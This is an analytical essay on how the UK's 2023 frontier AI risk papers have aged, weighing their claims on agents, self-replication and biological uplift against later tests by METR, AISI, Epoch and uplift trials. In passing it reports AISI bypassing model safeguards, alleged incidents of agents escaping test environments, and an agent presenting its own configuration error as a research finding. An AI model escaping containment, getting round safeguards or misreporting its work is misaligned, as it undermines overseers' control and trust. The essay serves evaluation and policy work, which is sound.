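# How government AI risk assessments go out of date, and how often they need updating

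## What official AI risk assessments claim, and how a claim goes out of date

In an official AI risk assessment, a government or an intergovernmental body sets out what AI systems can do and what dangers follow. Britain published an early one in October 2023. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* was a larger effort. 100 AI experts worked on it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with representatives of 30 countries on its advisory panel. A second edition came out in February 2026, and Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* summarizes it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is also an official assessment. The institute (AISI) is a British government body, set up in 2023, that tests advanced models so that governments understand the risks.

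Companies and regulators can use an official risk assessment as a reference baseline, an agreed starting point for their own assessments. This works only while the document is roughly accurate, and AI systems change faster than governments update their assessments. The British papers of 2023 are a good test case because they are old enough for later tests to provide evidence about many of their claims.

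### The British papers of October 2023

The UK government published three papers on 25 October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park the following week. The main paper, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. Eight outside experts, including Bengio, commented on it. The first annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, came from the Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts and sketched scenarios as far ahead as 2030. The second, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looks ahead only to 2025 and draws partly on intelligence assessments. According to the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the summit aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks that could inform how nations manage them.

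The papers had a modest official status. The UK government's *Frontier AI* opens with a note that it represents neither government policy nor the views of the eight experts, and Annex A, though not Annex B, is headed "Not a statement of government policy". The government had no obvious duty to revise a discussion paper for a summit, and it does not appear to have revised this one. All three papers now carry the line "Updated 28 April 2025", which could easily mislead a reader, because the log on the UK government page records one change since publication, the addition of a further annex of scenarios for 2030.

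The government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 that meant mainly the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, but the models that meet this definition change over time. Three years after the government writes that frontier AI cannot do something, a reader will naturally apply the claim to systems that nobody had built when it was written.

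### Why anyone needs a baseline

Suppose a company has trained a model that can talk a beginner through laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen. The beginner might have found the same answers in a textbook, so the company cannot tell whether the model is dangerous from the accuracy of its answers alone. It also needs to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, such as web search alone. To do that, the company has to decide what those other resources are.

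Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, uses the same wording. Meta instead compares its models with everything already available, including other companies' frontier models. Under Meta's rule, a model that gives novices such help might count as adding nothing if a rival had released an equally capable one a few months earlier.

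The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) treats the choice of baseline for measuring added risk as an open question among the large developers who make up its membership. A baseline fixed at one date gives consistency, but it puts a careful developer at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A baseline of whatever exists now allows "risk creep". If each of five successive models raises a beginner's chance of success by 10 per cent relative to the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but the fifth leaves that chance about 60 per cent higher than at the start (1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61).

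An official assessment from 2023, if it was accurate, stays useful indefinitely to a developer that uses a fixed 2023 baseline. The Frontier Model Forum said in June 2025 that Anthropic used such a baseline when it first assessed a model's risks before safeguards. But a developer that compares with the present needs a current assessment, and an old one can mislead it if nobody notices the date.

The European Commission's voluntary code for the most advanced models raises the same difficulty. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to take account of relevant risk information from the Commission's AI Office and from bodies it endorses, such as the international network of AI safety institutes, so an official assessment can become part of a company's own. The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one freely downloadable model is more capable.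 A company or regulator using last year's list of downloadable models could get that exemption wrong.

### Five kinds of claim

The claims in the three papers fall into five kinds, and they age at very different speeds.

Claims about what AI systems can currently do are the most likely to go out of date. For example, the UK government wrote that "No current AI systems have" the capability for autonomous replication, meaning that a system copies itself and keeps itself running across computers. It also judged that AI agents "struggle to perform most tasks". An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. In 2023 researchers typically built one by wrapping a language model in a program, called a scaffold, that prompted the model for a plan and then had it execute the plan step by step.

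Words like "struggle" and "most" are hard to compare across years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has supplied a measure that is easier to compare. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent is expected to complete with a stated reliability. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Human experts are timed on a set of tasks, the model attempts the same tasks, and a fitted curve (a logistic regression) gives the model's chance of success for each task length, on a logarithmic scale. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

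A model might complete 90% of the tasks that take an expert 10 minutes, half of those that take an hour, and 10% of those that take six hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. On a curve fitted to these results, its 80% time horizon is only about 19 minutes, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. Both figures measure how long the tasks take an expert, not how long the model works. METR's tasks are software tasks, and a model's horizon in a laboratory or a law office could be quite different.

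Claims about the state of the evidence describe what researchers know, but readers easily mistake them for claims about capability. For example, the government wrote that it was unclear whether models help with dangerous biology or chemistry more than existing tools such as web search do, because "studies do not yet control for this". A reader who remembers this as "no uplift in 2023" has mistaken a gap in the research for evidence that the models gave no additional help.

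A forecast that names a date expires on that date. In Annex B, for example, the UK government judged that "generative AI is unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", where "unlikely" meant a probability of 25 to 35 per cent.

Some claims are about rates of progress. The UK government said training data was growing by over 50 per cent a year, and reported research suggesting that better algorithms were roughly halving the computing power needed for a given result each year. For agents, the usual measure is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the time horizon takes to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, estimated that OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. It also estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. At seven months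 per doubling, the frontier moves from a one-hour horizon to a four-hour horizon in 14 months.

The last kind of claim concerns background facts that change slowly and that a new model's release does not immediately affect. The UK government wrote in Annex B that, for terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks, "dependence on physical supply chains will almost certainly remain an impediment". OpenAI made a similar point about nuclear weapons, which require fissile material and specialised equipment as well as classified knowledge. But Annex B also lists tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice, alongside components and manufacturing equipment as barriers to making weapons, and adds that these barriers "have been falling". A model might well supply some of that know-how but cannot supply fissile material, so I expect claims about know-how to go out of date sooner than claims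 about materials.

### How a claim expires

A newer model can make a claim false. This happens mostly to claims about what models can't do, because one counterexample disproves "no current system can do this". Claims about what models can do are more likely to stay true. In 2023 the UK government listed translation, summaries of long documents and working computer code among the things models could do, and later releases don't change that. An old assessment therefore tends to list too few abilities and to include limits that no longer hold. The Government Office for Science expected the first problem, at least for benefits, and wrote in Annex A of the UK government papers, "Any list of opportunities written now will date quickly". Claims about safeguards are an exception to the pattern. The government reported that simple tricks were often enough to make a model comply with a harmful request,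 and that claim would overstate the risk from a better-defended model.

Better studies can replace the evidence behind a claim even if no new model is released. If researchers had given one group of novices a 2023 model and another group only web search, the sentence about missing controls would have gone out of date the day they published, whatever the result.

Once the period a forecast covers has ended, the forecast can be checked against what happened, but it offers no guidance about the years that follow. Annex B also contains a judgment about "the next 18 months". Counted from publication, that period ended on 25 April 2025, three days before the government last updated the page, which still contains the phrase.

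The test behind a claim can also saturate, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The government cited calculus questions to show how fast models were improving. GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on them, and its successor, GPT-4, scored around the human median. Those scores remain accurate for those two models, but once every new model gets nearly full marks, the questions cannot show how much better the latest one is than the last.

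### Wrong when written, or outdated since

Some false claims in old assessments were already false when they were published. METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered its estimate for the same model to about 12 hours in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its statistical method, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Errors that understate a model's capabilities are harder to spot. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the UK government conceded in 2023 that capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess". Better prompts, tools and scaffolds can raise performance without any change to the model. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

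A claim is harder to classify when someone gets an old model to do something the assessment had ruled out. The claim was wrong when written if the assessors could have used the same method. If the method was invented later, the claim was fair when written and has since gone out of date.

Deciding between the two may require retesting the old model, which is not always possible. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates differed from the old ones but mostly fell within the old margins of error.

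A claim can also go out of date before anyone reads it. The evidence cut-off is the date when the writers stopped considering new models or studies, and the publication lag is the time from that date to publication. The Government Office for Science did its research for Annex A between April and September 2023. If the cut-off was the end of September, the lag was a little under four weeks, which is short for a government document. The office thanked its experts for putting up with "often unreasonable deadlines".

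 A model released in early October could still have falsified a sentence in it by publication day, with no mistake on the writers' part.

Publishing more often helps with claims that have gone out of date, but it does little for claims that were wrong from the start unless the testing also improves. The European Commission code calls for companies to leave a safety margin for both problems. It lists "capability improvements after the time of assessment" separately from "under-elicitation of model evaluations", its term for tests that fail to bring out what a model can do.

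## The 2023 judgment on AI agents against later tests

AutoGPT was the best-known AI agent of October 2023. Its scaffold prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, pass some of them to other copies of itself, save notes to memory and browse the internet. The UK government used AutoGPT as its example of an agent and judged that agents "struggle to perform most tasks". It wrote that they often got stuck in loops and "cannot self-correct", or "fail at crucial steps".

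The government also said that agents could already find specific information on the web, organise parties in a simulated world like the game *The Sims*, and solve complex problems in *Minecraft*. They could help with chemical synthesis by looking up information and writing code for laboratory robots.

The government gave little evidence for its negative judgment. It cited no source for its sentence about loops. It cited a 2023 study by Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) for a related limitation, that models become less reliable over a long sequence of steps. They built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents were inconsistent when asked to list the top ten BBC news articles, and they could not work out who a company had recently hired. The government also cited this study as evidence that agents could find information by browsing.

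The government expected agents to improve through better prompts, tools and scaffolds, extra training on specialised data, and teamwork between AI systems. All of these were cheap enough for a wide range of people to try. A better scaffold might, for example, help an agent correct its own mistakes, and the government cited two papers that had already tried something similar. The flat claim that agents "cannot self-correct" was therefore probably too strong when it was published.

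The government put its judgment that no system could replicate and adapt on its own under a separate heading, loss of control, because such a system would be much harder to control. It added that agents could already perform "some relevant tasks".

### Software tasks that take an hour or more

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing frontier models in November 2023, within weeks of the discussion paper, so its earliest results cover roughly the agents that the government had in mind. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best available models' success rate on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour had risen from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025.

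The institute usually ran each task ten times per model and averaged the success rates across tasks. Experts estimated how long each task would take a person. The tasks were well scoped, which makes them easier than much ordinary work, where part of the job is finding out what the client wants.

Other features of the design probably made the rise look smaller than it was. The institute often could not fine-tune the models, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build a scaffold to suit each one. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, so the older models may look better on the charts than they were when they came out.

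The institute also measured how much scaffolds contribute, using SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems. It compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The government was right about scaffolds, and testing only the bare model would have underestimated agents by about a generation. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or SWE-bench has become too easy to show the difference.

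### From minutes to most of a working day

METR's time horizons give a more detailed timeline. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of under ten minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes that August. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, the example used in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher.

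A model's chance of success can be far from even on a particular task, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from run to run. Someone who tried GPT-5 on a single two-hour task could easily have concluded either that the government's 2023 judgment was obsolete or that it was still correct, depending on the task.

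The numbers for 2026 are much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Within that range, the new model could be barely ahead of its predecessor or more than ten times ahead. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which also have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

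The same multiple on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By that reasoning, the first gains after the government's 2023 judgment were less impressive than the time horizons suggest, and those of 2025 were harder to achieve.

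### Copying itself

AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that measure the abilities a model would need to replicate. The tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

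The AI Security Institute published results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute nevertheless thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world.

One reason is that the tests are simplified versions of the real actions. Another is that the models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. Real replication requires completing every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power). If its chance at each of the last two stages were 20%, the figure would fall to about 1.4%. An agent that could retry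 failed stages would do better, but each retry would give someone another opportunity to catch it.

The institute also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This is a claim about what models tend to do, whereas RepliBench measures what they can do when a tester gives them the task. Either could go out of date without the other, and the claim about tendencies now looks weaker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments. Escaping a test environment is different from copying weights to another computer, but if the state is right, nobody can assume that agents will stay in the environments their developers put them in.

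The government wrote in 2023 that "No current AI systems have this capability", and AISI's tests two years later did not contradict that statement. The tests covered models released up to October 2025, so by December 2026 this official assessment was a year old and could not establish what the models of late 2026 could do.

### Agents at work in late 2026

Tasks with a clear right answer are convenient for testers, but few jobs consist of them. Two organisations have since tested agents on work that the organisations do themselves.

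OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. According to EconoTimes, it estimates that in October agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures are valuable because they come from real work, but they also depend on which tasks people give the agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if people hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if people learn to pick tasks that suit the agents. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only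 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Agents with time horizons of 12 hours or more complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, probably in part because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times skilled contractors who, much like new employees, have little background on the task. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a METR contractor much longer. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. When its researchers judged the agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, the agents did substantially worse.

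*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) set a stricter standard. It tested agents on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against the criteria an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

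One failure bears directly on the 2023 claim about self-correction. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It finished the experiment without getting stuck in a loop, but it did not detect its own mistake, and a person who read only the conclusions might also miss it.

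In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard.

That result is less reassuring for Epoch's staff than it sounds, because Epoch can remove a task from the test once agents master it. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing such tasks, agents will keep failing every task left in the test while they take over more of the work.

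METR reached a similar result by a different method. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Kinniment had also led the 2023 study with the BBC headlines. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

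Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the gap. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for success. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction cannot be checked this way, or can be checked only months later.

### When each sentence expired

The government's judgments on agents did not expire together.

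| What the government wrote in 2023 | When it stopped holding | What still holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents "struggle to perform most tasks" | By mid-2025 for tidy software tasks of about an hour; by early 2026 for those of several hours | Agents fall short of a professional standard on most open-ended work |
| Agents "cannot self-correct" | By August 2025 at the latest | They sometimes miss their own mistakes |
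| Agents "fail at crucial steps" | Has not expired | It happens later in the task and is harder to spot |
| Models are less reliable on long tasks | Has not expired | "Long" now means hours instead of minutes |
| Agents can perform "some relevant tasks" for replication | An understatement by summer 2025 | Later stages were still weak when AISI last reported |
| No system can replicate and adapt on its own | Still held in AISI's tests of 2025 | Unsettled for newer models |

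The first of these has no single expiry date because the government did not say which tasks it meant. By April 2025, o3 could do more than half of METR's software tasks that take an hour. AISI's figure for mid-2025 was lower, at just over 40%, because its group included every task of an hour or more, and the longer ones lowered the average. The judgment has lasted much longer for ordinary office work. Epoch's chart-making task is a rare case in which an employer has said publicly that AI could do one of its own tasks, and that happened only in October 2026.

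The date for self-correction is an inference because none of these tests counted loops or recoveries. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. To finish such a task, an agent has to change course when something fails. By August 2025 GPT-5 could reliably complete about a third of the tasks that take an expert around two hours, so "cannot" was no longer true of the best agents. "Often get stuck in loops" is harder to date. To explain the overall scores, AISI suggests that newer models keep track of where they are by reasoning step by step before they act. That would make loops rarer, but AISI did not measure them.

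The comparison between long and short tasks has held up best of the six. OpenAI's agents still do worse on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours, just as the agents of 2023 did worse when a job took many steps. Because the government didn't define "long" with a number, the sentence has stayed true while the length at which agents usually fail has grown from minutes to hours. It therefore offers very little guidance to a developer deciding whether an agent could do a day's work unsupervised.

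## The 2023 judgment on biological risk against later studies

In its October 2023 discussion paper, the UK government made two separate claims about biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the impact of current AI systems on these risks was "still limited", which is a claim about what AI can do for someone who wants a weapon. It also said that studies had not yet controlled for web search, which is only about what researchers had measured.

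The government had no comparison against web search, so it could not have measured AI's effect and found it small. It seems to have based its judgment instead on how hard the laboratory work is. It wrote that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work, but that advances in AI and laboratory automation could soon lower some of them. It also acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk.

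### The first comparisons with web search

The claim about evidence was out of date after three months, when the research institute RAND published a study in January 2024. In it, small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and the web and others with only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the uplift studies published since 2023, lists the study as having 15 teams and finding no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

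A few days later OpenAI published a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. It compared people who had GPT-4 and the web with people who had only the web. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Participants in RAND's study used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. OpenAI's study used a research version with fewer restrictions, and its result comes closer to what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards.

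An update in February 2024 would have deleted the sentence about missing controls and reported that two controlled studies had found no clear advantage in planning. It would have kept the judgment "still limited", with better evidence than the government had when it wrote it. That evidence was still weak, because small studies easily miss moderate effects and neither study included laboratory work. Anthropic reported another null result in 2024, from a trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

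### Models overtake PhD-level experts

Meanwhile, the models' scores on biology questions were rising fast. The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts. Models overtook these experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best model was as much as 60% ahead.

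That 60% is relative to the experts' score. A model 60% ahead of an expert score of 38% gets about 61%, so it still answers roughly four in ten questions wrong. Models caught up later in chemistry.

Other tests came closer to laboratory work. In mid-2024 a model outscored experts for the first time on troubleshooting questions, which are about what has gone wrong with an experiment. By late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models began to write feasible protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. By mid-2025 models also beat experts at giving advice based on images of an experiment.

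The government had said that 2023 models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". Within a year, that description understated how well models could troubleshoot, but their design ability was more uneven. On one computer-based design task, models could find the right components in online databases but struggled to put them together correctly.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

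All of those results compare a model with an expert, so they don't measure how much a model helps a person. To measure that, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a difficult virology experiment. One group used frontier models, and the other had only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, where 1 would mean no difference).

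Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of a group succeeds, its odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.52, which correspond to a success rate of 34%. So the AI group in that case would be about 3.4 times as likely to succeed, even though its odds are 4.7 times as high. The same odds ratio can describe very different situations:

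| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with AI at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI did not publish the success rates with its odds ratio, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the actual result. The share of novices who would still lack a feasible protocol after using AI ranges from more than 95% in the first row to less than 20% in the last. The odds ratio also doesn't measure whether the people who wrote a feasible protocol could have carried it out.

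It does answer the question the government had left open, at least for written work. AI added a great deal to what novices could do with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a similar result from eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

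### Why three developers added safeguards in 2025

Developers had been using tests like these to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that knew less than an expert probably could not replace one. METR (2026), an essay by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial, explains why this stopped working. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. The test can therefore no longer rule out danger, although a model that outscores experts might still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

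Three developers responded with precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level in its tests. The first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report recorded these decisions that October.

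Anthropic based its choice partly on its own trial. People who had Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*'s comparison of studies. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day without the stricter safeguards, the ratio was 1.70. These are ratios of scores, so they cannot be compared directly with AISI's odds ratio.

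The three decisions are weak evidence that the models gave serious help, because each company acted because it was uncertain. They are much stronger evidence that "still limited" had become too confident, since the people with the best access to the models could no longer confirm it.

The safeguards also created a gap between what a model can do and what an attacker can get from it, which the 2023 sentence had combined under "impact". AISI stress-tested two models released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed about 10 minutes to make the first comply with requests for help with biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, although it has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

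This protection lasts only until a comparable open model is released, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That estimate comes from general tests and software tasks, so the gap in biology could differ. If it was similar, attackers could have downloaded a model about as capable as Opus 4 by early 2026.

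### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most biological weapons work is done in a laboratory, and the laboratory studies published before 2026 were very small. One had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped them. Another, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten, and its results favoured AI but were inconclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The developers' filters for dangerous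 requests were switched off, so refusals were less of a problem than in RAND's study.

The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did in AISI's writing study, about 25% of the AI group would have finished. That is close to the forecast of a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that once respondents knew the result and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer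 together.

The trial is less reassuring than its headline result. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. More of its members also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

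The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though there may be none, and an average effect of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

It is hard to say how this carries over to a real attacker. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than it would be in reality. But an attacker could take more than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than these participants, 40% of whom never gave a model an image. The researchers advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

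### Missing skills or bad advice

The obvious explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to do the work by hand. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, the result should hold for years, because a model that knows more facts would not remove that obstacle.

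*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different explanation for part of it. The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. That 21% success rate suggests that most people failed at the lab work, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

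This shows that many people had failed before hands-on skill became the deciding factor, partly because of the models. It does not prove that they would have succeeded with better advice. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

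AISI's internal studies also suggest that lack of skill is not a fixed barrier. Novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. However, AISI has not published the numbers, and Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where they looked for it. AISI's result may also reflect motivation, since keener participants may both use the model more and work harder.

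The trial's result is partly about tacit knowledge, which changes slowly, and partly about the errors of particular models. The part about model errors was already out of date when the reanalysis appeared in November 2026.

### Trials take longer than model releases

The models that participants used changed during the eight-week trial, because the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out. METR counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session on 22 August 2025. By then Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

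Preparation took longer than the trial. Four people spent more than a year designing and piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The study cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. Much of the cost is fixed, so testing another model on participants already recruited is fairly easy, and a second trial should be quicker to set up. METR proposes running a trial about every six months.

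Later trials have not filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of its model Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

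The trial's design cannot support that conclusion. Every participant had an AI model, so the trial could at best show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. That is a reasonable question for a company that measures added risk against models already available. But the trial did not measure how much either model helps compared with the internet alone, which is the comparison the UK government found missing in 2023. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

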